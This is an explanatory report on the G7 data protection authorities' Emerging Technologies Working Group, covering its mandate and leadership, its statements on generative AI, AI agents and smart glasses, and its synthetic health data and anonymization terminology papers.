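# The G7 Privacy Regulators' Emerging Technologies Working Group and Its Work on AI

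## What is the working group, and who leads it?

The Emerging Technologies Working Group (the working group) is made up of staff from the privacy regulators of the G7 countries and the European Union, who study artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies together. The G7 is an informal group of seven large economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The working group reports to the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable (the Roundtable), where the heads of these regulators have met every year since 2021. The British regulator currently chairs the working group, having taken over from the Canadian one.

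A data protection authority (DPA) is a public regulator that supervises and enforces privacy or data protection law. It handles complaints, investigates companies and government departments, receives reports of data breaches and publishes guidance. Canada's authority, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC), oversees the Privacy Act, which covers federal institutions, and a separate law for private companies. According to its annual report for the year to March 2025, *Prioritizing privacy in a data-driven world*, the OPC accepted 1,279 complaints and received 615 breach reports under the Privacy Act. It opened a joint investigation with its British counterpart into a breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe. It also asked the Federal Court to make Aylo, the operator of Pornhub, obtain meaningful consent from everyone who appears in images on the site. Some of its work concerned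 AI. LinkedIn, for example, paused training AI models on Canadian members' data while it discussed privacy concerns with the OPC.

### Members and the working year

The Roundtable includes seven national authorities: the OPC, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), France's Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI), Italy's Garante, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Unlike the others, the FTC is a general consumer protection and competition agency that also handles privacy cases.

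The EU sends two bodies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities of the EU's member states, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. The CNIL listed both as members in *G7 Data Protection Authorities* (2022) and *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026). Both also took part in the 2024 Rome meeting, according to the EDPS's *G7 Roundtable 2024* (2024). The ICO's notice of the first meeting, which wired-gov carried as *G7 data protection and privacy authorities' meeting* (2021), listed only the seven national authorities, so the EU bodies may not have been members at the start. With the French, German and Italian authorities, five of the nine members now work under EU data protection law.

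The Roundtable's host changes with the G7 presidency. The UK hosted in 2021, followed by Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada and France. In *G7 2026* (2026), the CNIL gave the Roundtable three aims: to exchange information, to let the heads of the authorities discuss strategy, and to seek common positions "as far as possible".

In a typical year, the Roundtable adopts an action plan, which lists tasks for its three working groups, and staff work on those tasks between meetings. At the annual meeting, the heads review the results, adopt any documents that are ready and publish a communiqué, a joint text on what they discussed and agreed. Canada hosted two meetings in 2025 instead of one, in person in June and online in December. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner Dufresne concludes G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable* (2025), the heads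 adopted the plan for 2026 at the December meeting, and the OPC handed the role of host to the CNIL.

The CNIL's *Membership and outcomes* (2026) lists the plan that the Roundtable adopted in Tokyo in June 2023 as the "2024" plan, and the plan adopted in October 2024 as the "2025" plan. Adoption dates therefore identify the plans more clearly than these names do.

### Origins

Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, chaired the first Roundtable, which was held online on 7 and 8 September 2021. Three of its seven topics concerned technology: AI, online tracking, and the digital tools that governments and companies had quickly introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communique* (2021) records that they agreed to argue for a central role for DPAs in AI governance, start a dialogue on principles for responsible development, and share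 intelligence on novel uses of AI. The authorities also wanted "red lines" for AI systems incompatible with their values, and they left the follow-up to staff.

At their Bonn meeting in September 2022, the authorities reported on this staff work under the name "Technologies Working Group". The ICO hosted the group, which had taken up the same three topics. Each authority had told the others what it had done on them since the first meeting, and all agreed that the group should keep meeting regularly. In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2022), they also made the Roundtable permanent, with yearly meetings of commissioners and continued exchange among experts. Until then, each presidency could choose to repeat or drop it.

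Also in Bonn, the PPC proposed organising the work under three pillars. The first is "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese government idea from 2019 about moving data across borders without lowering its protection. The second is emerging technologies, and the third is cooperation on enforcement. By the Tokyo meeting of June 2023, each pillar had its own working group, and the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *G7 DPAs' Communiqué* (2023) refers by name to the Emerging Technologies Working Group, chaired by the OPC. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview* dates the dedicated groups from 2022. The authorities did not explain how the ICO's group became the OPC's, but the two clearly deal with the same subject.

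### The mandate

In all three action plans since Tokyo, the authorities say they want to promote the development and use of emerging technologies "in ways that reinforce trust and respect privacy". The tasks under this aim have become looser with each plan.

In June 2023 the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities assigned the working group two papers. One was a reference document comparing how members define the main terms for making data less identifiable. The other was a worked example of synthetic data, meaning artificial records that reproduce the statistical patterns of real ones. The plan specified the scenario, in which researchers would learn from medical prescriptions without seeing any individual's prescription. The group was also to promote principles for facial recognition that the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide network of privacy regulators, had adopted in 2022. The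 plan was much vaguer about generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or other content), on which members would "collaborate" and "explore how best to protect privacy".

In their October 2024 plan, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities prioritised knowledge exchange and included no new paper. Members would compare how they assess technologies such as AI and online tracking, hold workshops for one another's staff, and look for chances to act together on AI and biometrics. They would follow new AI legislation, particularly the role it gave data protection authorities, and keep working on children's use of AI. They would also publicise the two papers the group had already finished.

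In June 2025 the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) reported that the group was working on three specific topics under this plan: connected home devices, good practice for assessing outside technology suppliers, and the sharing of knowledge on AI, including agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention). They aimed to have the working groups' items ready for adoption that December. The paper on connected devices did not reach the Roundtable until June 2026. The authorities announced no finished paper on outside suppliers at either meeting.

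On 10 December 2025, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) asked the group to take "a horizon-scanning approach", meaning to look out for new technologies that might call for joint work. They gave smart glasses, agentic AI and cybersecurity as examples. Their plan has a separate heading for children's privacy, with a task to explore trends that build on the work on connected devices. The CNIL's *Overview* (2026) summarises the same plan and adds a "particular focus on the protection of minors" to the whole emerging technologies pillar.

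The authorities did not explain this shift. A list of named papers suits a group with two clear jobs, and the group had finished both by October 2024. A looser mandate lets staff turn to a product such as smart glasses without waiting for the next plan. It also makes the group harder to hold to account, because outsiders can check whether a terminology paper exists but have little to inspect after a staff workshop.

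### Chairs and lead authorities

The leadership has gone from the ICO to the OPC and back again.

| Date of record | Group | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 (Bonn) | Technologies Working Group | ICO, as host |
| June 2023 (Tokyo) | Emerging Technologies Working Group | OPC, as chair |
| October 2024 (Rome) | Emerging Technologies Working Group | OPC, as chair |
| June 2025 (Canada) | Emerging Technologies Working Group | ICO, as chair |
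| December 2025 (online) | Emerging Technologies Working Group | ICO, as leader |
| May 2026 (CNIL website) | Emerging Technologies Working Group | ICO, as chair |

The second handover, from the OPC to the ICO, took place between 11 October 2024, when the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2024) still described the OPC as chair, and 19 June 2025, when they described the ICO as chair. They gave neither a date nor a reason. The closest they came to an explanation was saying in the Rome communiqué that they intended to assess and "where appropriate re-calibrate" their internal governance as the Roundtable entered its fifth year. The working group on data transfers replaced one of its two chairs, the CNIL, with the BfDI in the same months, so a general reshuffle seems likelier than a decision specific to emerging technologies. The OPC may also have wanted a lighter load because it was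 about to host the 2025 Roundtable, although the PPC co-chaired the enforcement group in the year it hosted in Tokyo.

One or two authorities lead each paper, and the chair is not always one of them. For example, the ICO led the synthetic data paper while the OPC chaired the group.

| Paper | Lead | Who put it out |
|---|---|---|
| Case study on synthetic data | ICO | The working group, by October 2024 |
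| Terminology for anonymization, pseudonymization and de-identification | OPC | The Roundtable, October 2024 |
| Statement on AI and Children | Garante and OPC | The Roundtable, October 2024, from the working group's draft |
| Connected home devices and children's privacy | ICO | The Roundtable, June 2026 |

Three authorities therefore led all four papers between them, and much of this division of labour dates from the Bonn meeting. The ICO had prepared a short text for that meeting on privacy-enhancing technologies (techniques that let people use or share data while revealing less about individuals), the OPC one on de-identification, and the Garante one on the role DPAs should play in AI governance. The regulators seem to have kept to subjects they already knew. The others have been more active in other groups. The FTC and the PPC run the enforcement group, and the BfDI helps to run the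 one on data transfers.

Other G7 documents on AI have a different origin. The Roundtable adopted a statement on generative AI in 2023 and another on the role of DPAs in trustworthy AI in 2024, both in its own name. The CNIL alone produced a compendium on smart glasses, which the heads discussed in Paris on 25 and 26 June 2026. In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2026), the members "take note" of the compendium, which is weaker than adopting it.

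That meeting left the working group's next tasks open. The authorities promised to keep identifying technologies that may challenge privacy and to share what they learn about smart glasses and agentic AI, but they announced no new action plan or year-end online meeting. The latest known plan, from December 2025, covers only 2026. After the Paris meeting, the CNIL reported that the FTC will chair the next Roundtable in the United States in 2027, but it gave no date, city or theme.

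### Legal standing

Neither the working group nor the Roundtable has legal powers. The regulators set up the Roundtable by agreement among themselves, and in 2021 they described it as a "flexible environment" for discussing matters of mutual interest. Their papers are not binding, even on members. A manufacturer that disregards the advice on connected home devices can face legal action only if its conduct breaches the law of a country where it does business, and the regulator there has to bring the case under that law.

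Those laws differ, and so do the powers that come with them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023) describes how four members of the forum dealt with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in different ways within about four months in 2023. In March, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy over possible breaches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In May, the OPC opened an investigation with Canadian provincial authorities. In June, the PPC sent a letter warning the company to comply with Japan's privacy act, especially on sensitive data. News of an FTC investigation followed about two weeks after the Tokyo Roundtable. Only the Italian order had an immediate effect on the service, and the Garante suspended it after OpenAI published a notice on how it uses personal data in training and gave users a way to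 refuse.

The gaps also affect smaller matters. The American statute on children's online privacy does not cover teenagers, so the FTC protects them through a general ban on unfair practices. In Canada, the OPC recommended that the national tax agency make three changes after an employee revealed an adopted child's new name to a biological parent. The agency accepted two and declined the third, which would have required it to monitor its own compliance for a year.

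Because its members are in such different positions, the group can agree only on advice that each can give under its own law. The June 2023 plan reflects this in its section on facial recognition, under which members were to argue for safeguards "as and where appropriate in members' jurisdictions" and cite the shared principles in their own documents on AI. The group's texts can affect companies mostly through such citations, when a national regulator uses them in its guidance and casework.

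## How has it dealt with generative AI and AI agents?

The working group has dealt with generative AI and AI agents mostly through private exchanges between its members' staff. It has published no paper of its own on generative AI in general or on agents. The heads of the authorities, acting as the Roundtable, adopted a statement on generative AI in June 2023 and another on their role in AI governance in October 2024. They have published little more than a paragraph on agents.

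### The 2023 Statement on Generative AI

The heads of the G7 data protection and privacy authorities met in Tokyo about three months after the Garante's order against OpenAI, and adopted their *Statement on Generative AI* on 21 June 2023. In *G7 DPAs define priorities for the coming year*, Schlegel, an official of the German authority, describes it as the Roundtable's first separate paper on the challenges of AI.

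The authorities' main claim was that current law already applies to generative AI, even while countries are still writing laws specific to AI. A company that trains a model on personal data therefore answers to privacy regulators now, before any AI law passes. The claim leaves questions open because the authorities did not explain what current law requires. For example, they raised the question of legal authority for using personal data in training but did not say whether a company may collect that data from public web pages.

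They set out eight areas of concern:

| Area | What worried the authorities |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Whether companies may process personal data, especially children's, in training data, users' conversations and generated content |
| Security | Attacks that extract personal data from a model or defeat its privacy protections |
| Accuracy and fairness | Generated personal information that is wrong, out of date or discriminatory |
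| Transparency | Tools that people cannot understand, especially when they make or support decisions about individuals |
| Documentation | Whether developers keep technical records that allow a check on compliance |
| Individual rights | Whether people can see, correct and erase their data, and refuse fully automated decisions with significant effects |
| Accountability | Who is responsible for what in the AI supply chain |
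| Limited collection | Whether companies collect only the personal data that a task needs |

The security concern includes model inversion, which means working backwards from a model to the personal data in its training set. For example, a hospital might train a text generator on letters about its patients. An outsider who knows a patient's name but has no access to the hospital's files could then type the opening of a typical letter about that patient, and the model could complete it with the real diagnosis because it memorised the letter during training.

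Responsibility becomes unclear when one company builds on another's model. One firm might train a general model, another might adapt it for recruitment, and an employer might then use it to summarise job applications. If a summary wrongly attributes a criminal record to an applicant, the applicant will probably complain to the employer, who can correct the summary but not the model. The authorities did not work out who should be responsible for such an error, but they asked developers and providers to make sure that organisations using their systems can meet their own privacy obligations. They also wanted developers to consider privacy from the design stage and to record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to individuals.

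The only enforcement case the authorities described was Italy's. They said the Garante had temporarily suspended "the services that use generative AI in Italy" over a possible breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Italian law, had lifted the suspension after improvements, and was still investigating. They named no company, and their wording could suggest that Italy had suspended every such service, although the order concerned only OpenAI. They concluded from the case that companies that follow the law and talk to regulators can help to make these products responsible.

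At the end of the statement, the heads referred further work on generative AI to their working groups on emerging technologies and on enforcement cooperation.

### From the statement to the action plans

This referral led to few visible results. The action plan from the same meeting set out the synthetic data and terminology papers in detail, but on generative AI the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities made only three general commitments: to collaborate on it "from an ethical, legal, social, and technical perspective", to contribute to discussions in other international forums, and to explore how best to protect privacy. They did not ask for a paper, and they did not mention generative AI in the enforcement group's tasks, although they had just referred the subject to that group. In their communiqué, they wrote that the emerging technologies group "has committed to" the synthetic data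 study but only "intends to collaborate" on generative AI.

By October 2024 the group had drafted one text about AI, the Statement on AI and Children. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities presented it as continuing the work they had started with the 2023 statement. It comes closest to being a result of the referral, but it covers only children and leaves out most of the general questions from Tokyo.

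The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities then dropped generative AI as a separate heading, and the term does not appear in their October 2024 plan. Alongside the workshops and the work on biometrics, online tracking and AI legislation, they asked the group to share strategies for supervising and enforcing the law on AI. This could help a regulator with an open case, but it would rarely produce anything for the public.

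In December 2025 the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities listed "knowledge sharing on AI" as part of the work the group had completed that year, but they did not say what members had shared or learned. Six months earlier, they had included this item among those they hoped to complete "for adoption" in December, which suggests that they may have expected a document.

They also named agentic AI, smart glasses and cybersecurity as subjects to watch in 2026. The news service MLex covered the same meeting in *Agentic AI, data transfers among G7 privacy authorities' 2026 projects* (2025), which summarises a statement by the German authority and says the members "committed to joint projects" on the three subjects. In the plan, which all the members endorsed, they agreed only to try to understand technologies that "may warrant further collaboration", which is a step before a joint project.

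### The claim to a place in AI governance

The heads' other statement on AI, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024), concerned the authorities themselves. They adopted it in Rome while governments were turning general principles for AI into law, and cited the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe convention and a US executive order. New laws need supervision, and the authorities argued that governments must include them in AI governance "by design", just as developers must build data protection into AI.

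They asked policymakers and other regulators for adequate staff and money, and for approaches to AI that recognise what DPAs can contribute. They gave five reasons:

- DPAs already put human rights and the protection of individuals at the centre of their work.
- Many of them already apply principles that also appear in AI governance, such as fairness, accountability, transparency and security.
- Personal data is at the core of AI development, so DPAs already supervise an essential part of it.
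- They can examine both how a company develops a system and how others use it, and so can deal with problems before they spread.
- They have long experience of regulating data-driven processing.

As evidence of this experience, the authorities listed cases on subjects including facial recognition, manipulative AI tools aimed at children, measures against tax evasion and the handling of employees' data. They also stressed their independence, which they said keeps their decisions impartial. They accepted that they would have to work with competition, communications and consumer protection regulators, but wanted DPAs to be "at the forefront" of that cooperation.

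The argument works best for AI systems that process personal data. Someone who gets a false answer about themselves from a chatbot already has a reason to go to a DPA. The argument is weaker for harms that do not depend on personal data, such as using a model to find flaws in software. The authorities noted that AI can lead to stereotyping and discrimination even against people whose data it does not process. This is a good reason to regulate AI, but they did not explain how a DPA would gain the power to act in such cases.

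The DPAs also had an interest in the outcome, since they were asking for money and influence for themselves. They did not estimate how much more money they needed or show that the cases they listed had changed how companies build AI. They do have real experience, but they left governments to judge whether it makes them better suited to lead than another regulator.

### AI agents

The heads of the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities discussed agentic AI in Paris, a year after it entered the working group's programme. In their communiqué, they named four possible challenges for privacy: the systems' significant autonomy, an increasingly complex supply chain, automated decision-making and reduced human intervention.

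They did not explain these further, but an example shows why they matter. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a medical appointment, and the agent searches the user's email for earlier test results, sends a description of the symptoms to a clinic's booking system and accepts a time without asking again. Because the agent chooses its own steps, neither the user nor the provider may know in advance which data it will use. The model's developer, the company that offers the agent and the clinic's software supplier may each handle part of that data, which makes it hard to say who must answer a complaint. If the booking system ranks patients by urgency, it may give someone a late appointment before any staff member has looked at the case.

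The authorities had already raised much of this in the 2023 statement, including responsibility in the supply chain and the right to refuse fully automated decisions. Agents make these concerns more urgent because they act on their own output. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may act on its mistake, for example by sending an email, before anyone can step in.

The authorities promised only to "continue to share information to improve our collective knowledge of these systems". They gave developers no advice, not even general advice like that in the 2023 statement. The CNIL reported agentic AI as a topic of discussion, separately from the documents the heads adopted. The law firm A&O Shearman also noted in its summary of the meeting, *G7 data protection and privacy authorities discuss key data protection issues*, that the authorities had produced no joint statement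 on agentic AI.

The heads may have moved faster in 2023 because several were dealing with the same company at the same time. They cited no comparable case on agents. The authorities could still have explained how the principles in the 2023 statement apply to agents, without describing any particular product. Advice on a technology that changes this quickly can soon be out of date, which is some reason for caution, but those principles were broad enough to avoid that problem.

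### Smart glasses

There is more published material on smart glasses, though the CNIL produced it alone. These glasses have a built-in camera and microphone, and many connect to an AI assistant. A wearer can ask the assistant to describe the scene or translate what someone is saying, and the system then takes a picture or records sound to answer. An AI company may therefore receive pictures or recordings of people nearby without their knowledge.

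The CNIL made smart glasses a priority of its 2026 presidency and prepared a compendium, *Smart glasses*, for the Paris meeting. It covers types of device, their uses in fields such as surgery and warehouse work, and the views of regulators. It reports concerns including that bystanders can rarely tell when someone is recording them, and that nobody has properly tested whether the small indicator lights on the frames give enough notice. Getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible. Companies that want to use recordings to improve AI models need a legal ground for this new purpose, and in the ICO's view they must also inform the wearers.

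Many of these concerns come from older texts, particularly a 2014 opinion by an EU group of regulators, a 2015 paper by an international working group and a 2019 report by the EDPS. All three predate the current generation of AI assistants. The CNIL acknowledged that some of its sources may describe a situation that has since changed.

The compendium also covers members unevenly. The CNIL listed recommendations from the Japanese, British and Canadian authorities, the EDPS and itself, but none from the FTC, the Garante or the BfDI. The Japanese recommendations concern cameras that identify faces and advertising screens that analyse them, and the British and Canadian ones are mostly about connected devices in general. The United States appears mainly through a class action in California, whose claimants say Meta failed to disclose that contractors watch videos from its glasses. The compendium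 is a useful collection of references, but it also shows how little most members had written about smart glasses specifically. The CNIL hoped only that the compendium could help to develop "future common positions".

European regulators reached a common position less than four months later, when the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) on 13 October 2026. The statement addresses who has to protect bystanders, a question the compendium leaves largely open. Under the GDPR, a person who shares a video only with a friend is exempt as a private user, but a person who posts it publicly is not. The EDPB said this exemption does not cover the manufacturer or the provider of the AI service. When such a company decides why and how to process the data, it has to comply with the law itself and should not rely on wearers to inform the people around them.

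This is a change of emphasis from the CNIL's own advice to users, which the compendium also summarises. In *Smart glasses* (2026), the CNIL asked wearers to inform people nearby, switch off functions they no longer need and obtain consent before using images. Manufacturers, unlike wearers, can change the product. The EDPB suggested bright lights, sounds, notifications on nearby phones and distinctive designs.

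The EDPB was also stricter about AI training. It considers "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent, "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for this purpose, according to Rijo (2026) in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*. Rijo adds that the statement does not bind any specific company or name any manufacturer.

There is little evidence that the G7 work led to this result. The EDPB cited the compendium twice, but only to describe how the glasses are used and to note that some establishments restrict them. Both times it named the author as "G7 Data Protection Authorities", although the CNIL alone wrote the document. The CNIL had proposed the expert report that the EDPB published alongside its statement, and had said by June that it wanted to pursue the legal questions at the EDPB. It therefore probably had more influence as an EDPB member than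 as the G7 host. The EDPB also had an easier task, because its members all apply the GDPR, while the Roundtable would have to find wording that also suits Canadian, Japanese, British and American law.

The European position could still weaken. Soares (2026) reported in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that EU member states support changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and remove an unconditional right to object. However, five EU countries, including France and Germany, have called for a coordinated European approach to Meta's smart glasses.

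### Private exchange or published results?

Regulators have good reasons to talk in private. They can discuss open investigations and admit what they do not understand, which would be hard to do in a joint paper. A member that has already examined a company's model can save another member months of work. More published guidance might also add little to what already exists. In their 2024 statement, the authorities pointed to a resolution on generative AI by the Global Privacy Assembly and a paper on large language models by the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology.

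Nobody outside the group can tell whether the exchange works, because the authorities have not said how many workshops they held on AI, what these covered or whether any regulator changed its approach as a result. In its May overview of the group's output, the CNIL (2026) listed no paper on generative AI in general, and the only paper to follow in June was the one on connected home devices.

Outside commentary does not fill the gap. For instance, Inside Privacy's *UK and G7 privacy authorities warn of privacy risks* summarised the 2023 statement for companies. A&O Shearman noted that there was no joint statement on agents but did not say whether this mattered.

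Larger and more varied groups of regulators have published on AI, so differences between national laws do not fully explain the silence. CADE's *Twenty data protection authorities commit to trustworthy data governance for AI* describes a joint statement from September 2025 in which regulators promised, among other things, to clarify the legal bases for using data in AI. In February 2026, according to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, 61 authorities supported a statement on realistic AI images of people. Such statements may not change much in practice, but companies and the public can read them and hold regulators to them.

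The working group could publish more without giving up confidentiality. It could list its workshop topics, or the questions regulators intend to ask about AI agents, without revealing anything about an open case. The PPC's work on a repository of public enforcement cases may also help. Under the December 2025 plan, the enforcement group is to work with the emerging technologies group when cases in the repository point to trends in new technology. That would give the two groups a concrete way to work together on AI, three years after the heads referred generative AI to both.

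## What do its papers on synthetic data and anonymization say?

The June 2023 plan set two tasks, a case study on synthetic data and a paper on terminology. The case study covers the technical steps that make health records less revealing, and the terminology paper covers when privacy law stops protecting such data. The regulators present neither document as legal advice.

### How the health case study works

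In the ICO's *G7 DPAs' Emerging Technologies Working Group use case study*, an imaginary national health authority wants software that shows where certain illnesses are common and where to put clinics and emergency services. An outside company will design and test a prototype. The company needs detailed records because regional totals would hide patterns that the software has to find. Real prescriptions would reveal people's illnesses, so the authority makes synthetic ones for the company to use. The numbers in the case study are fictitious, but the working group chose realistic ones.

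The authority's regional branches first pool their records, which cover about 60 million people in 700 million rows. Each row lists the medicine, dose, frequency and duration, the month and year, the health condition, the area of the pharmacy, and the patient's age range, sex, gender and area of residence. The working group judged that the synthetic data would be much less useful if each branch made its own and pooled only that.

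The authority's analysts then remove direct identifiers and fields they do not need, such as the time of the prescription. They convert the rest to common codes and study how the fields relate to each other. This helps them choose a generator, the model that will produce the artificial records. The working group mentions three types:

- A Bayesian network records which fields depend on which. It might hold the probability of diabetes for each age range and the probability of each medicine for someone with diabetes, and then draw artificial patients from those probabilities.
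- A variational autoencoder learns to compress records into a short code and rebuild them. It makes new records from new codes.
- A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other. One produces records and the other tries to tell them from real ones.

The analysts train the generator on 70% of the data and keep 30% for validation. If training goes on too long, the generator may memorise particular records instead of learning general patterns. Its performance on the validation data then starts to fall, so the analysts stop the training, a technique called early stopping.

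They also add random noise during training. In a neural network, the noise goes into the gradients, the calculations that determine how the model adjusts after processing some examples. In other models, it goes into the objective function, the formula that training optimises.

### Differential privacy

The working group wants this noise to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) gives the definition for everything one person contributes:

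Pr[M(D₁) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ Y]

D₁ and D₂ are two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's data. M is the procedure, including its random noise, and Y is any set of possible outputs. The output is at most e^ε times as likely to fall in Y with one version as with the other.

Epsilon (ε) therefore controls how much an observer can learn from one person's presence in the data. With an epsilon of 0.1, an output can be at most about 1.1 times as likely with that person's real data as without it. With an epsilon of 1 the limit is about 2.7 times, and with 10 it is about 22,000 times, which gives very little protection. A smaller epsilon requires more noise, which makes the synthetic data less accurate.

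### Testing the synthetic data

To check that the data is still useful, the analysts count combinations of three attributes, such as age, condition and medicine, in the real and the synthetic data. For each combination, they divide the difference between the two counts by the real count. The average of the results is the mean relative error. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the case study:

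| Combination | Real count | Synthetic count | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50–60, diabetes, medicine A | 200 | 190 | 5% |
| Aged 30–40, asthma, medicine B | 50 | 55 | 10% |
| Aged 20–30, rare disease, medicine C | 10 | 12 | 20% |

The mean error is 11.7%. The rare disease has the largest percentage error, although its count is off by only two people and the diabetes count is off by ten. A low average can hide a large error in a small group, so planners should also look at the separate figures.

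The analysts also compare the distribution of each field and the correlations between fields, and remove implausible records, such as a contraceptive pill prescribed to a man.

To test privacy, they try to match synthetic records to real patients and reject records that are too close to the originals. An external security company then simulates three attacks. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a known person's record was in the training data. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker uses known facts about a person, such as their age and district, to try to infer something sensitive, such as a diagnosis. The third is model inversion, the attack on training data that the Roundtable raised in its 2023 statement.

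The authority does not share the generator, logs access to the original data and forbids its contractors from re-identifying anyone. The working group notes that research on these attacks is fairly new, and advises repeating the assessment regularly.

### Gaps in the design

The working group does not discuss the following problems, but they follow from its own description.

The paper gives no value for epsilon, which determines how much privacy the added noise provides, and says only that it should be "appropriately set". A health authority could follow every step with an epsilon of 0.5 or 50 and give its patients very different protection. The working group may have feared that readers would treat any number as an official standard, but it could still have explained how to choose one.

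It also does not specify whether the noise protects a row or a patient. The data has 700 million rows for 60 million people, or about 12 rows per patient on average. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data with differential privacy, says methods for tables usually assume one row per person. To protect someone with 12 rows at a given epsilon, the analysts would have to run such a method at one twelfth of that epsilon. If they instead set epsilon to 1 for each row, this patient's guarantee would weaken to an epsilon of 12, and the limit would rise from 2.7 times to about 163,000 times. A patient with 60 prescriptions would have even less protection. *Differentially Private Inference for Longitudinal Linear Regression* (Sopa, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) likewise calls row-level protection inadequate when each person contributes several observations.

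These figures are worst cases, and a more detailed analysis can sometimes prove a stronger privacy guarantee. According to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), practitioners usually avoid the problem by keeping only one randomly chosen record per person. Here that would discard more than 90% of the rows. It would also undercount people with several long-term illnesses, who matter most for planning health services. The authority could keep more rows per patient, but it would have to add proportionally more noise.

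To apply any such cap, the analysts must know which rows belong to the same patient. Software often tracks this with an identifier column, as *DPolicy* (2025) explains, but the analysts in the case study remove direct identifiers at the start. They could instead replace each identifier with a random code and delete the code after applying the cap.

They would need the same code to split the data properly. If they split it row by row, about 99% of patients with 12 prescriptions would have some in both the training and the validation data. A generator that had memorised a patient's repeat prescriptions could then do well on the validation data, so early stopping might end training too late.

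The treatment of rare cases is also confusing. The working group wants to oversample them so that the software can handle unusual situations, but in a later step the authority removes outliers that represent rare cases or people. The two steps are compatible only if the analysts distinguish a rare situation, such as a sudden outbreak in one district, from a rare person. Copying a real patient's rows before training would increase that patient's influence on the generator, so it would be safer to write artificial emergencies by hand.

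Rejecting synthetic records that closely match real ones can reveal information. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) made this point about exact matches three years before the case study. In a large enough synthetic dataset, the absence of a plausible record suggests that it matches a real person's record. Rejecting close matches also uses the real data again after the noisy training, so the differential privacy guarantee no longer covers the final dataset.

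The working group promises that no real patient data will leave the healthcare system, but then has the authority give the outside software company "a subset of real prescription data" to test whether an attack works. The working group may have meant the security company, but that company is also outside the healthcare system.

### What later research adds

Several studies published since the case study suggest that these gaps matter. *MIA-EPT* (2025) describes a membership inference attack that uses only the synthetic records, and it reports measurable leaks from some of the best current generators of tabular data. Keeping the generator secret, as the health authority does, would not stop such an attack.

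Distance checks, which measure how far synthetic records are from the nearest real ones, are not enough either. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found that they consistently missed leaks, even when the synthetic data contained values that identify one person. One unusual value makes little difference to the distance when all the other fields differ. The study recommends membership inference attacks instead, so the working group was right to include them.

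*Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) compared attacks across 9 generators and 57 datasets and found that none was consistently the best. A security company that tries only one attack could therefore miss a leak that another attack would find.

Even so, patients in synthetic data are not necessarily easy to identify. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) acknowledges that membership attacks on synthetic data have had limited success. *PSyGenTAB* (2026), which presents a generator for clinical data, reports strong resistance to them on a diabetes dataset. But it also describes the known risk that more faithful copies of the population can preserve traces of individuals. The health authority, which wants both great detail and a "negligible" risk, may have to give up some of the detail.

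### One dataset under several laws

Suppose a hospital replaces the names in its patient records with codes and keeps the list that links them. The file still contains exact dates of birth and postcodes. Whether the hospital can call this file "de-identified", and what follows if it does, depends on the country. The G7 data protection and privacy authorities' *Reducing identifiability in cross-national perspective* (2024) compares the relevant definitions:

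| Law | Label | Main test | Does it remain personal information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data Protection Act | De-identified | Nobody can link the data to a person without further information | Yes |
| Quebec privacy laws | De-identified | The data does not identify anyone directly | Yes |
| US health privacy rule (HIPAA) | De-identified | There is no reasonable basis to believe that the data can identify someone | No |
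| Ontario health privacy law | De-identified | Identification is not reasonably foreseeable, even with other information | No |
| EU and UK GDPR | Anonymous | Nobody can identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used | No |
| Japan's privacy act | Anonymized | Nobody can identify a specific person, and the process follows official standards | No |

In Quebec, the coded file would probably count as de-identified, because it no longer names anyone. The same is true in the UK if the hospital also keeps the list separate and secure, though UK law uses the term only in connection with the criminal offence of re-identifying people. Privacy law would still protect the file in both Quebec and the UK. The file would probably fail the American and Ontario tests, because a date of birth and a postcode together can identify one person.

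The hospital could replace the dates with age ranges and the postcodes with large regions. Under the American rule, it could then ask an expert to confirm that the risk of identification is very small. Or it could remove a specified list of identifiers, provided it does not know that the remaining data could identify someone. Either way, the file would fall outside the rule, and it could include a code that lets the hospital re-identify patients later. Under the EU and UK GDPR, a file with such a code would normally be only pseudonymized, and at least the hospital would have to treat it as personal data.

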